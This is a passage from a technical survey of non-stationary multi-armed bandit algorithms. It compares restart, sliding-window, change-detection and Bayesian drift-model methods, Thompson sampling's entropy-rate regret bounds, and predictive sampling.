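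Besbes and colleagues also gave an algorithm, Rexp3, that nearly achieves this rate. It restarts Exp3, an algorithm for arbitrary reward sequences, about every (T/V)^(2/3) rounds. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, proved that if the learner knows V, UCB with periodic resets, a sliding window or discounting also has the best possible order of regret. This is consistent with Mendelson and Tadmor's T^(2/3) lower bound for sliding-window UCB, because a problem with one breakpoint can have a V of up to 1. Sliding-window UCB can therefore be optimal for a given variation budget but not for a given number of breakpoints.

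### When changes keep coming

All four regret bounds grow more slowly than T only if changes become rarer as the run gets longer. Suppose the means jump with probability 0.001 in every round. The stretches between jumps then last 1,000 rounds on average, and the learner loses about √1,000 ≈ 32 in each while it finds the new best arm. Over a million rounds, there are about 1,000 stretches and the learner loses about 32,000. Over ten million rounds, it loses about 320,000. Knowledge from one stretch doesn't help in the next, so a longer run doesn't reduce the loss per round.

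Steady drift has the same effect. If the means move by 0.0001 per round, the total change V is 0.0001T, and V^(1/3) T^(2/3) is about 0.046T. Besbes and colleagues note that this explains an earlier result by Slivkins and Upfal, who found regret proportional to T when means follow Brownian motion, a continuous random walk.

In simulations of 3,000 to 40,000 rounds, with two arms whose means followed opposite sine waves, Besbes and colleagues estimated how Rexp3's regret grew with the horizon T. With a fixed variation budget, it grew as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67. With a budget proportional to √T, the estimated exponent was 0.92 instead of the predicted 0.83, and with one proportional to T^0.8 it was 0.99. In theory, regret has to grow in proportion to T only when the budget does, but in these runs it nearly did so with a budget that grew more slowly.

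Because of such steady losses, Min and Russo measure regret per round. They relate it to the entropy rate, which is how much new uncertainty each round adds.

### A second bandit that chooses the window

Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2018), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, first considered a fallback window that doesn't depend on V. Its regret still grows as T^(2/3), but in proportion to V instead of V^(1/3). Their better solution, *bandit-over-bandit*, treats the choice of window as another bandit problem:

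1. Divide the run into blocks of equal length, and list a few candidate windows, each longer than the last by a constant factor.
2. At the start of each block, let Exp3 choose a window.
3. Run sliding-window UCB from scratch with this window until the block ends.
4. Give Exp3 the block's total reward as the reward for its choice.

Exp3 suits this job because it makes no assumption about how the rewards of the candidate windows change from block to block.

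Short blocks reduce the loss from choosing a bad window, but they limit how long the window can be. With H rounds per block, there are T/H blocks, and a single bad choice can lose up to H, so Exp3's regret is of order √(T/H) × H = √(TH). But each block starts with no data, so no window can be longer than H, and a learner that starts over every H rounds loses about T/√H. The two losses are equal when H = √T, and each is then T^(3/4). For a million rounds, this means 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds and a loss of order 31,600, about three times the 10,000 that a learner who knew V could achieve when V = 1. If V is above about 32 in this example, the V^(1/3) T^(2/3) term is larger than T^(3/4), and not knowing V no longer changes the order of the regret.

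Guarantees are weaker when each arm's mean reward is a weighted sum of the arm's features. *Randomized Exploration for Non-Stationary Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2019) gives a regret of order V^(1/4) T^(3/4) for three algorithms in this setting that use bandit-over-bandit.

Cheung and colleagues also simulated a budget that grew as T^(1/3). Bandit-over-bandit had much lower regret than sliding-window UCB with the fallback window.

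### Scheduled re-tests of rejected arms

Auer, Gajane and Ortner (2019), in *Adaptively Tracking the Best Bandit Arm*, were the first to reach the optimal rate in the number of breakpoints without tuning an algorithm to that number. Their algorithm, AdSwitch, works in episodes, each starting with all arms marked good. The learner plays the good arms in turn, rejects an arm when its average is clearly below another's, and records the gap. A new episode begins if a good arm's average reward differs too much between two stretches, or if a re-test finds that a rejected arm has changed.

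The schedule of re-tests is what makes this work without knowledge of Υ. For each rejected arm, the learner considers possible changes of size d = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, down to about a sixteenth of the recorded gap. In every round of episode ℓ, it starts a test for changes of size d with probability

$$d\,\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{K\,T\ln T}}$$

and then plays the arm until it has 2 ln T/d² new rewards, enough to estimate its mean to within about d.

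The probability of starting a test for a change of size d is proportional to d, so the average loss from waiting is the same for every size of change. If a rejected arm becomes better than the leader by d, a test starts after √(KT ln T/ℓ)/d rounds on average. The learner loses d in each round, for an average total of √(KT ln T/ℓ). Summing over all episodes gives regret of order √(KΥT ln T). The full theorem has Υ+1 in place of Υ. Auer and colleagues point out that the lower bound of √(KΥT) applies even to a learner who knows Υ, so not knowing the number of breakpoints adds at most a logarithmic factor.

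At realistic horizons, however, the constants are a serious problem. Suppose one of two arms is worse by 0.2 and nothing ever changes. Over a million rounds, the algorithm starts a test for changes of size 1/64 about once every 336,000 rounds, but each test needs about 113,000 plays of the worse arm. By a rough calculation, tests of this size alone would take about 200,000 plays and lose about 40,000 in reward, while full-history Thompson sampling would lose less than 50 in the whole run. Smaller constants would reduce the loss, but the proof would no longer apply.

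### Copies on several time scales

MASTER is a more general method that wraps an algorithm designed for fixed rewards. Wei and Luo (2021) presented it in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* as a way to get optimal dynamic regret from almost any such algorithm, including ones for problems where actions affect future situations.

MASTER runs in blocks whose length is a power of two. One copy of the base algorithm covers the whole block, and MASTER schedules shorter copies at random. A block of 1,024 rounds, for example, has four slots for copies of 256 rounds, each filled with probability 1/2, and 64 slots for copies of 16 rounds, each filled with probability 1/8. In each round, the shortest copy that covers the round chooses the arm, and all others pause. A new copy has no data and therefore tries every arm, so the short copies re-test neglected arms.

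In every round, the algorithm must also supply an optimistic estimate of the best mean reward. MASTER restarts everything if either of two tests signals a change. The first does so when a finished copy has earned much more than the lowest recent estimate, which means that some arm has improved. The second does so when the estimates since the start of the block are much higher than the rewards, which means that the arms have declined.

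The published guarantee was the better of √(ΥT) and V^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithms. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, then calculated when the tests can signal anything at all. In a run of a million rounds, the second test requires the estimates to exceed the rewards by more than

$$\frac{18\,(\log_2 T+1)\,\ln T}{\sqrt{T}} \approx 5.2$$

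on average, although rewards and estimates are all between 0 and 1. Both tests can work only in runs of at least 1.24 billion rounds, or 143 billion with two arms and Wei and Luo's own settings. The regret bound is larger than T itself, and therefore says nothing, until about 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds.

Gerogiannis and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with five arms and 100,000 rounds. MASTER detected no changes in any setting and performed much like an algorithm that restarts at random in 5% of rounds. Methods based on change detectors, including versions with no forced exploration, performed best across the simulations. In the setting with about ten breakpoints and moderate jumps, KL-UCB with the likelihood-ratio test signaled an average of 8.9 changes per run. When the jumps were tiny, it signaled only about 1.5 changes per run.

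In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) found an error in Wei and Luo's proof of the guarantee. One lemma calculates the probability of scheduling a copy as if an earlier condition had no effect on it, although the condition changes the distribution. The rest of the regret analysis depends on this lemma, and Gerogiannis et al. know of no way to repair it.

### Restarting only after significant shifts

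AdSwitch starts a new episode when any arm's mean has clearly changed, even if the best arm is still the best. Suk and Kpotufe avoid such restarts by checking only whether any arm is still worth playing. Each episode begins with all arms as candidates. The learner spreads its plays over the candidates and drops an arm when it detects a loss from that arm of order √(Kn), up to logarithms, over some stretch of n rounds. A new episode begins when no candidates are left. If both headlines lose clicks at night, the ranking stays the same and the learner keeps its data.

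A dropped arm may improve, so the learner also schedules *replays*, in which all arms become available again for a limited time. After s rounds of an episode, a replay of length m starts with probability 1/√(ms), so about 2√(n/m) replays of this length start in an episode of n rounds. Each adds at most about √(Km) to the regret, because the learner drops bad arms again during the replay. Replays of each length therefore add at most about 2√(Kn) in total, and replays of all lengths together increase the regret only by a logarithmic factor.

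The resulting regret is of order √(KLT) for L significant shifts, up to logarithms. It is also at most of order √(KT) + (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3), where √(KT) is the regret a learner incurs even without changes. If a stretch between significant shifts lasts n rounds, the arm that is best at the end was worse than the then-best arm by at least √(K/n) at some point during it, so the means must have moved by about that much. Many significant shifts therefore require a large variation budget V, which gives the second bound.

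The logarithmic factor is not small, though. A run of a million rounds has about 20 possible replay lengths, and with two arms, each can add as much as 2,800 to the regret.

### Thompson sampling without knowing the amount of change

None of these four methods uses Thompson sampling. Bandit-over-bandit tunes a version of UCB, while AdSwitch and the algorithm by Suk and Kpotufe eliminate arms by comparing averages. MASTER accepts other algorithms, but they must supply an estimate that is almost never below the best mean reward. Thompson sampling's highest draw is often below that mean, so it would need a separate upper bound. *Randomized Exploration for Non-Stationary Stochastic Linear Bandits* includes a discounted Thompson sampling algorithm for arms with features, but the paper's bandit-over-bandit rate is for algorithms that don't randomize.

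The closest thing to such a guarantee for Thompson sampling comes from change detection. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, extended DAL, the framework that adds a detector and forced exploration to an algorithm for fixed rewards. If the algorithm's regret over n rounds is at most R(n), DAL's regret is of order

$$(\Upsilon+1)\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{\Upsilon+1}\right)+\sqrt{K(\Upsilon+1)T}$$

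up to logarithms, for an ordinary bandit with K arms. Agrawal and Goyal's gap-free bound for Thompson sampling, √(KT ln T), meets the theorem's condition on R. Thompson sampling inside DAL would therefore have regret of order √(K(Υ+1)T), again up to logarithms. The learner doesn't need to know Υ, because the amount of forced exploration depends on the number of restarts so far.

The theorem requires changes to be large enough to detect and far enough apart, and the recommended schedule makes the required gap between changes very long. With ten arms and 50,000 rounds, the formula gives one cycle of ten forced plays about every 165,000 rounds before the first restart, more than three times the length of the run. The detector needs many such cycles before and after each change, so the guarantee can't apply to runs of this length.

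DAL nevertheless did very well in simulations with 50,000 rounds, where Gerogiannis and colleagues placed no limit on how close together the changes could be. In most of these experiments the detector also used the rewards from the algorithm's own plays, which probably explains most of DAL's success. These rewards help it detect a decline in the leading arm, but it could still miss an improvement in a neglected arm. DAL also had the lowest regret, or nearly the lowest, on nine real datasets that included click logs, stock prices and clinical trials.

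Under drift, DAL had mixed results against WeightUCB, which discounts old rewards and was given the true amount of variation in each run. At the slowest drift, WeightUCB's regret was 7.3 times DAL's in one type of problem and 3.4 times in another. At faster drift, WeightUCB had lower regret than DAL in two of the three types.

Gerogiannis and colleagues also tried directing more of the forced plays to the arms with the strongest evidence of a change. Over a million rounds, this cut the average detection delay from 7,482 to 3,288 rounds and regret from 20,989 to 18,320. Over 50,000 rounds, it made almost no difference to regret. They did not run DAL with Thompson sampling in any of these experiments.

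Other Thompson sampling methods don't need to be told the amount of change, but they have no regret guarantee for changing rewards. Mellor and Shapiro's algorithm can learn the rate of change as it runs, and the threshold in e-ATS doesn't depend on how much the rewards change. Gulati and colleagues compared this threshold with a likelihood-ratio threshold that they tuned separately for each of 20 combinations of arms and horizon. On their main suite, the tuned version had a regret of 0.0387 per round against 0.0390 for e-ATS, so tuning for the number of arms and the horizon helped very little. However, e-ATS fixes the effective memory of its discounted posteriors at 200 rounds, which is a guess about how fast the rewards change.

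## Building a model of the change into the posterior

Windows, discounting and change detectors all discard old rewards by a rule separate from the learner's beliefs about the arms. A learner can instead assume a probability model of how the means change and use Bayes' rule to infer the current means from all past rewards. Thompson sampling then works as before, playing each arm with the posterior probability that it is currently the best. Old rewards lose influence because, under the model, they are weak evidence about the current means. Mellor and Shapiro's algorithm does this for means that jump at random times. For means that drift, the calculation is easiest when rewards are normally distributed.

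### A mean that drifts a little each round

Suppose an arm's reward is the number of minutes a visitor spends on a page. Visits vary around the arm's mean with a standard deviation of 1 minute, and in each round the mean itself moves by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 minutes. Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, uses a model of this kind, with drift variance v and noise variance s. Here v is 0.01 and s is 1. The learner's posterior for each arm is a bell curve with mean m and variance P. In each round, the learner does the following:

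1. Add v to the variance of every arm, because every mean may have moved.
2. Draw a value for every arm from its posterior and play the arm with the highest draw.
3. For the played arm only, use the reward r to calculate

$$w=\frac{P}{P+s},\qquad m \leftarrow m+w\,(r-m),\qquad P \leftarrow (1-w)\,P$$

These updates are a simple case of the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity from noisy measurements. The weight w determines how far a reward moves the mean. It is large when the learner is uncertain about the arm and small when rewards are noisy. The table shows one arm that starts with a posterior mean of 5 minutes and a variance of 0.09.

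| Round | Event | Variance before the draw | Weight w | Mean afterwards | Variance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | played, reward 6 | 0.100 | 0.09 | 5.09 | 0.091 |
| 2 to 41 | not played | rises to 0.491 | – | 5.09 | 0.491 |
| 42 | played, reward 6 | 0.501 | 0.33 | 5.39 | 0.334 |
| 43 | played, reward 5 | 0.344 | 0.26 | 5.29 | 0.256 |

A reward of 6 raises the mean by 0.09 in round 1 and by 0.30 in round 42, because 40 rounds of possible drift have made the older evidence less relevant.

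If the learner plays the arm in every round, w and the variance after each play both settle at about 0.095. The weight of every older reward is then multiplied by about 0.905 per round, as under discounting with γ = 0.905. For slow drift, the effective memory is roughly the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the drift, which is 10 rounds here. With a drift standard deviation of 0.01 minutes per round, it would be about 100 rounds. The learner therefore has to know or estimate how fast the means drift, instead of choosing a discount factor.

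The two methods differ more for arms that haven't been played recently. Under the drift model, 40 rounds without a play raise an arm's variance from 0.095 to about 0.5. Discounting with γ = 0.905 shrinks the arm's weighted number of plays from 10.5 to 0.19 over the same period. If the sampling variance is 1 divided by this number, it rises to about 5.2. Discounting would make the learner re-test these arms far more often than this drift justifies.

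Min and Russo describe the version for means that drift but keep returning to a long-run average. Before each draw, the learner also moves every posterior mean slightly towards that average. The posterior variance of a neglected arm then levels off at the long-run variance of the arm's true mean. If v = 0.01 and each posterior mean moves 1% of the way to the average per round, this limit is about 0.5, and the learner ends up as uncertain about a long-neglected arm as it was at the start.

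Yes/no rewards have no equally simple update, because a beta distribution does not stay beta once its mean drifts. Other models of change need their own filters. ROGUE-TS, from *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025), uses a filter designed for arms whose effect wears off with repeated use.

### Switching between known situations

In the drift model, each arm's mean reward changes independently, so a reward from one arm gives no information about the others. *Non-Stationary Latent Bandits* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2020) links the arms by assuming that the environment is always in one of a few hidden states, such as a reader's current interest, and that the state determines the mean rewards of all arms. A company can often learn these states and the probabilities of moving between them from past data. The learner keeps a probability for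 each state, draws a state from these probabilities and plays the arm that is best in that state.

Suppose arm A has a mean reward of 0.6 and arm B 0.4 in the first state, and the reverse in the second. The state switches with probability 0.01 each round. The learner is 99% sure it is in the first state, and then A fails nine times in a row. Each failure is 1.5 times as likely in the second state, and after the ninth the probability of the first state has fallen to 47%. The learner is now more likely to play B than A, though it has seen no recent rewards from B.

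This addresses the hardest problem for the earlier methods, an improvement in an arm that the learner rarely plays. It works only if the states link the arms in this way.

### Regret and the entropy rate

Russo and Van Roy's argument for fixed rewards bounded Thompson sampling's regret using the information ratio and the learner's initial uncertainty about the best arm. Min and Russo extended it to a best arm that changes. Let $A^*_t$ be the best arm in round t. The *entropy rate* of the sequence of best arms is its total entropy divided by the number of rounds:

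$$\bar H_T=\frac{H(A^*_1,\dots,A^*_T)}{T}$$

The entropy rate is low if the best arm rarely changes, and also if it changes often but predictably. If Γ is the largest value of the information ratio in any round, the expected dynamic regret satisfies

$$\frac{D_T}{T}\le\sqrt{\Gamma\,\bar H_T}$$

The proof follows the same steps as the one for fixed rewards, but with a different limit on the total information. For rewards between 0 and 1, Thompson sampling's information ratio is still at most K/2 when the means change, because this limit depends only on the learner's beliefs in a single round. Whatever the learner finds out about one round's best arm is also information about the whole sequence of best arms, so the total information can't exceed the entropy of that sequence, $H(A^*_1,\dots,A^*_T)$. With fixed rewards, the total was at most ln K for the whole run, so regret per round fell towards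 zero. When the best arm changes, each round can add to the entropy.

Take two Bernoulli arms and suppose that the best arm switches with probability 0.001 in each round. The entropy rate is then at most

$$-0.001\ln 0.001-0.999\ln 0.999\approx 0.0079$$

The entropy rate of 0.0079 nats per round would be lower if past switches helped to predict future ones. A nat, the unit of entropy calculated with natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits. With two arms, Γ is at most 1, so Thompson sampling with the correct posterior loses at most √0.0079 ≈ 0.089 per round, or about 89 between one switch and the next.

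This bound is loose for most problems. Suppose the means are 0.6 and 0.4 and swap at each switch. A learner told the time of every switch would play the worse arm about 85 times per 1,000 rounds, by the formula ln T/kl, and lose about 0.017 per round. Thompson sampling also has to detect the switches, so it loses more than this, but the bound of 0.089 is about five times as large. If the gap between the arms is below about 0.18, as with two headlines whose click rates are 6% and 5%, the bound is useless because even choosing at random loses less.

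Most of the 7.9 nats that each switch adds specify when it happened, since identifying one round in a thousand takes ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats. A learner can do well knowing only roughly when a switch happened.

However, no other argument could improve the general bound by much. Min and Russo constructed problems in which every algorithm loses at least a constant times σ√(K/τ) per round, where σ measures the spread of the rewards and τ is the average number of rounds between changes of the best arm. In the example, σ√(K/τ) is 0.022, and the bound is about four times as large because it includes a logarithm for the timing of the changes.

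*Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (Mandl and Kekkonen, 2026) studies drift when the options form a continuous range, such as all possible prices. In each round, a fresh random reward curve replaces a share ε of the variance of the old one. For very smooth curves, the paper's bound on regret per round is of order ε^(1/4), up to logarithms, so drift 16 times slower halves the bound. The algorithm plays the option with the highest posterior mean plus a bonus, instead of sampling from the posterior. Earlier analyses had to multiply the bonus by a number that grew with time. Mandl and Kekkonen keep this number constant, because drift makes the posterior widen again around any option the algorithm has not played recently.

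### When all arms move together

The entropy rate depends only on which arm is best, so changes that affect all arms equally do not affect it. Min and Russo tested whether such changes are in fact harmless. They simulated two arms, each with a mean that is the sum of a common part and a part specific to that arm. Each part is a smooth random curve with a variance of 1 and its own time scale. With a time scale of 10, values ten rounds apart have a correlation of 0.61, and values 30 rounds apart are almost uncorrelated.

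In one illustrative run, the common part had a time scale of 10 and the arm-specific parts had a time scale of 50. Both arms' mean rewards rose and fell sharply, but the best arm changed only five times in 1,000 rounds. This is consistent with the theoretical rate of about one change every π × 50 ≈ 157 rounds.

They then varied both time scales and averaged regret over 1,000 runs of 1,000 rounds for each setting. They tested Thompson sampling with the exact posterior, Thompson sampling with windows of 10, 50 and 100 rounds, and a sliding-window UCB. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, so a single reward gave little information about which arm was better. For every algorithm, regret depended strongly on the arm-specific time scale and hardly at all on the common one.

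The simulation is better evidence for this than the theorem. With an arm-specific time scale of 50, the entropy rate is at most about 0.039. The rewards have a total variance of 3, so the information ratio is at most 12. The theorem's upper bound on regret is then about 0.68 per round, which is higher than the regret of about 0.57 from choosing at random.

A change in rewards does not always change which arm is best. Min and Russo proved a version of the variation-budget bound that counts only changes in the gaps between arms. A drop that lowers every click rate by the same amount uses none of this budget, but it uses some of the budget that Besbes and colleagues defined.

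Website tests may often have this structure. In a test of two page designs, for example, both response rates may follow the economy or the company's advertising. Sweeney, van Adelsberg and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Model Misspecification on Bayesian Bandits*, call this *cointegration*, a term from economics for two series that each drift without limit but stay linked. They built a Thompson sampling model that uses the link and found that regret can stay finite even though the rates never stop drifting. This agrees with the entropy-rate bound, which falls to zero over a long run if the best arm never changes.

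A change that affects all options alike can still mislead a learner that ignores it. Suppose headline A gets clicks from 6% of visitors on weekdays and 3% at weekends, and headline B from 5% and 2%. A is always better, but if 30% of A's visitors and 80% of B's came on weekdays, B looks better overall, with a click rate of 4.4% to A's 3.9%. Thompson sampling can cause this error because it shifts visitors between headlines as it learns, so each headline may get a different mix of days. A trial that splits visitors evenly every day avoids it because both headlines get the same mix.

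Qin and Russo (2022), in *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation*, designed *deconfounded Thompson sampling* for this problem. It suits a company that wants to run a test and then use one option for everybody. The algorithm maintains a posterior over how each arm performs on each kind of day. It samples from that posterior, calculates each arm's average over the normal mix of days, and plays the arm with the highest average, whatever day it is. Their regret bound depends on how precisely the learner could know an arm's average if it had played only that arm so far, since no amount of exploration on a Tuesday can show how an arm performs at weekends.

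They simulated a week-long test with 100 visitors per day. An even split, a method that gradually drops bad arms, and their algorithm all chose a nearly optimal arm in the end, but their algorithm lost the least reward during the test. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which assumed that all days were alike, often failed to collect the data needed to choose a good arm. A UCB algorithm often failed in the same way, even though it accounted for the day of the week.

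### Change that follows the clock

If the best arm depends on the time of day, the learner can treat the hour as context and keep a separate posterior for each hour, so it never has to discard or discount old data.

Suppose arm A has a mean reward of 0.6 and arm B has 0.4 during the day, the means swap at night, and day and night alternate every 500 rounds. Over 50,000 rounds, a learner that keeps separate counts for day and night plays the worse arm about 125 times in each, according to the formula ln T/kl, and loses about 50 in total reward. A learner that restarted exactly at every change would play the worse arm about 77 times in each of the 100 phases and lose about 1,530.

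Min and Russo use a similar case to show that the entropy rate can be a better measure of difficulty than the number of changes. In their example, a system's state in each hour is a known daily pattern multiplied by a random factor for that day, plus hourly noise. The best arm could change almost every hour, so the problem would look hopeless if judged by the number of changes. But the known pattern adds nothing to the entropy rate, which is at most the entropy of the hourly noise plus a 24th of the entropy of the daily factor. *Learning and Optimization with Seasonal Patterns* (2020) also treats seasonal patterns as an exception to the difficulty of learning under fast change, and gives examples such as a fashion retailer setting its prices.

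Keeping separate counts for each arm in each of the week's 168 hours would require 336 posteriors for two arms, and each would receive few rewards. A model that shares information between similar hours, or that assumes the hour affects all arms equally, learns faster if its assumption is right.

### Resetting on a schedule

Sometimes the learner knows when a change will come but not what the new rewards will be. Shao (2026), in *Periodic Bootstrap Thompson Sampling For Periodically Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proposed a simple method for this case. At the start of each predicted period, the learner resets all its posteriors. It then plays every arm in turn for a set share of the period, called the bootstrap phase, and uses ordinary Thompson sampling until the next reset. (The statistical method called the bootstrap, which resamples data, plays no part in it.)

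Knowing when the best arm can change helps in theory. Suppose there are ten arms and the best arm is redrawn at random from all ten every 1,000 rounds. If the learner knows the schedule, the entropy rate is at most ln 10/1,000 ≈ 0.0023. If the best arm instead switches to one of the other nine with probability 0.001 in each round, the rate is about 0.0101, and Min and Russo's theorem gives a regret bound about twice as high. The theorem doesn't cover periodic bootstrap Thompson sampling, because its forced plays change the probabilities with which Thompson sampling chooses arms. Shao proves no regret bound for the method.

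Shao tested the method on simulated ratings from 0 to 10 with ten arms. In one type of problem, a single arm was far better than the rest. In the other, all ten means came from a uniform distribution. There were two or ten periods, and the bootstrap phase took up 10% or 20% of each.

Periodic bootstrap Thompson sampling had lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling in nearly all of these tests. The exception was a run in which the same arm was best before and after the change, so the reset discarded useful data. Predicting a period 5% too short or too long raised regret only a little. Even when the predicted period was half or twice the true one, the method eventually did better than ordinary Thompson sampling.

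These results are limited evidence because they compare the method only with ordinary Thompson sampling, which the earlier sections show does badly after large changes. A window or a change detector might have done as well without a schedule. The forced plays also lose a lot of reward. When ten means are drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, the best is about 9.1 on average, while a random arm averages 5. Playing all arms equally in 10% of the rounds therefore loses about 0.4 per round over the whole run, in addition to any loss from Thompson sampling's mistakes.

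Although the method is for periodic rewards, Shao's simulations drew new means at every boundary, so no pattern repeated. If Monday's best arm is also the best next Monday, discarding the data at each reset wastes the learner's most useful information. For future work, Shao suggests keeping selected information between resets.

### When the model of the change is wrong

In Min and Russo's simulation, Thompson sampling was given the exact process that generated the rewards, including both time scales. A real learner doesn't start with this information. Min and Russo point out that a company with thousands of past tests can use them to estimate the time scale of changes, or can treat it as uncertain and give it its own prior. This leaves open how much a bad estimate matters.

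The one-arm example gives a rough answer. Suppose the learner plays the arm in every round and the true drift is 0.1 minutes per round, as before. The table shows the posterior mean's typical long-run error under three assumptions about the drift.

| Assumed drift per round | Effective memory, rounds | Actual typical error | Error implied by the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
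| 0.1 (correct) | 10.5 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

When the amount of drift is uncertain, overestimating it is safer than underestimating it. Assuming ten times too much drift and assuming ten times too little lead to similar errors, but assuming too much makes the posterior wide, so the learner explores more than it should. If the learner assumes too little, its estimates are off by about seven times as much as the posterior implies, so it is confident and often wrong.

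*A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) reports that in simulations, bandit algorithms based on Kalman filters did very well with both drift and sudden changes, but were "somewhat sensitive" to the assumed noise levels.

The form of the model can be wrong too. Sweeney and colleagues ran Thompson sampling with several models on data simulated to resemble real website tests. When response rates drifted, a model with fixed rates became overconfident and explored too little, so it might never find the better design. When the designs' rates drifted together, a model in which each rate drifted independently explored too much. It treated the stable difference between the designs as uncertain, so it took too long to declare a winner or never did.

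*Non-Stationary Latent Auto-Regressive Bandits* (2024) tested a related mistake with a UCB algorithm: assuming the wrong number of past values. An unseen quantity drove the mean rewards, and each of its values depended on the previous five. The algorithm did about as well when it assumed six as when it knew the right number. When the assumed number was much too small or too large, it did nearly as badly as an algorithm that assumed fixed reward distributions, but no worse on average.

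An agent can also mistake noise for drift, because both make rewards vary. Piray simulated an agent that couldn't update its estimate of the noise and therefore attributed nearly all the variation to drift. It explored the noisiest arms 2.6 times as often as an agent that estimated both, even though a single play of those arms gives the least information.

A wrong model can also lead the learner to collect data that seem to confirm it. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyzes Thompson sampling with fixed reward distributions and two models of the rewards, both wrong. If each model fits the rewards from the arm it recommends better than the other model does, the posterior eventually concentrates on one of the models. Which one depends on chance, and the learner may play the worse arm forever. A model in which the arms drift independently gives some protection,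 since the posterior of a neglected arm keeps widening until the learner tries it again. Models that link the arms don't have this safeguard, because the learner can become sure about an arm without playing it.

Hong and colleagues allowed for imperfect models by treating the model as uncertain. Their second algorithm starts with a prior over the mean rewards in each state and the probabilities of moving between states, and updates both as it learns. If the prior's average predictions are off by up to ε, their regret bound grows by ε per round. They consider this pessimistic, since the learner corrects its model over time. The rest of the bound is also weak. For their simulation with five states and a change every 200 rounds, it comes to about 3,100 before any constant factor, in a run of only 2,000 rounds.

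In experiments with five arms, five states and imprecise initial knowledge, however, both of their algorithms earned more than Thompson sampling or UCB with a change detector, even though the researchers had tuned the detectors. The algorithm that allowed for model uncertainty also beat the one that treated its initial estimates as exact.

In a second test, Hong and colleagues used film ratings from 1,353 users of MovieLens, a recommendation site. They simulated a viewer who switched between the tastes of five real users about every 400 rounds. They built the learner's model from half of the ratings and the viewer's behaviour from the other half. The two algorithms again did much better than the tuned change detectors, especially early on, and allowing for uncertainty helped more as the run went on. However, the learner's model was wrong only in its details, since it had the right number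 of states and the right kind of switching.

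## Exploring when information goes out of date

Thompson sampling can perform badly even when the learner has exactly the right model of how rewards change and computes its posterior without error. The posterior gives the probability that each arm is the best one now. But finding the best arm is worthwhile only if it stays best for long enough, and Thompson sampling does not account for how long that will be.

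### Two coins

*Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* demonstrates this with a game. In each round, the learner tosses one of two coins and earns a dollar for heads. The first coin lands heads with probability 0.99. The second comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and the other half always land tails. In each round, a new coin from the bag replaces the second coin with probability 0.99. The learner knows all these probabilities but can't see when a new coin arrives.

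Always tossing the first coin earns 99 cents per round on average, and no strategy does better. One toss of the second coin shows which kind it is, but this information is almost useless because, after heads, the probability of heads again in the next round is only 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505.

Thompson sampling draws 0.99 for the first coin and either 0 or 1 for the second, then tosses the coin with the higher draw. Whatever the learner has seen, the draw for the second coin is 1 with probability at least 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. Thompson sampling therefore tosses the second coin in at least 49.5% of rounds and earns at most 50.5 cents on average when it does. Its average over all rounds is at most 0.495 × 50.5 + 0.505 × 99 ≈ 75 cents per round.

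The second coin really is the better one in about half of all rounds. It is better by one cent when it lands heads and worse by 99 cents when it lands tails, and this gamble makes sense only if the learner can go on using what it finds out. (The result doesn't contradict the entropy-rate bound by Min and Russo, which allows a loss of up to 83 cents per round here because the best coin changes so often.)

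The loss can be much larger with more coins. Suppose all but the first of K coins come from the bag, and 99% of the coins in the bag always land tails. Each of these K−1 coins gets a draw of 1 with probability at least 0.0099, so with 1,000 coins at least one almost certainly does. Thompson sampling then tosses one of these coins in nearly every round and earns at most 2 cents a round on average, while the first coin pays 99.

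The paper proves that for every ε between 0 and 1, there is a bandit with rewards of 0 or 1 in which Thompson sampling earns at most ε per round on average and another algorithm earns at least 1−ε. Thompson sampling can therefore come arbitrarily close to the worst possible result.

These failures depend on what the learner samples. If the second coin were replaced every round, the bandit would be stationary by Liu, Kuang and Van Roy's definition. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which keeps two counts per arm, would see tails half the time and soon stop tossing the second coin. A version that samples the type of the current coin would toss it in half of all rounds, forever. Both learners have a correct posterior, but one is for the average chance of heads and the other is for the current coin's type.

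### Why forgetting doesn't solve the problem

Windows, discounting and change detectors improve the learner's estimates of the current means, but the learner still chooses arms by the same Thompson sampling rule. According to the paper, every such variant tosses the second coin with positive probability, and any variant that properly uses the replacement rate tosses it at least 49.5% of the time.

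However, a variant that ignores the replacement rate can lose very little in this game. With a window of 1,000 rounds and beta posteriors, a second coin with no tosses in the window gets a posterior draw above 0.99 in 1% of rounds. After a single tails, this falls to 1 in 10,000 rounds until the toss leaves the window. By a rough calculation, the learner tosses the second coin about twice in 1,100 rounds and loses less than a tenth of a cent per round.

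The more general problem with forgetting is that a learner shortens its memory when the arms change faster, and so explores more. But faster change also makes the result of each trial useless sooner. If the arms change fast enough, the learner should stop exploring altogether.

### Sampling the future

The *durability* of information is the degree to which a reward seen now still helps to predict later rewards. Rewards from an arm with a fixed mean are useful forever, while a toss of the second coin tells the learner almost nothing about the next round. Predictive sampling takes durability into account by changing what the learner draws. In each round, it does the following:

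1. Draw a complete sequence of future rewards for every arm, from the next round onward, according to the current beliefs.
2. For every arm, calculate the expected reward in the current round as if the learner knew that this future would happen.
3. Play the arm with the highest expected reward.

If $H_{t-1}$ is everything the learner has seen before round t, the value for each arm in step 2 is

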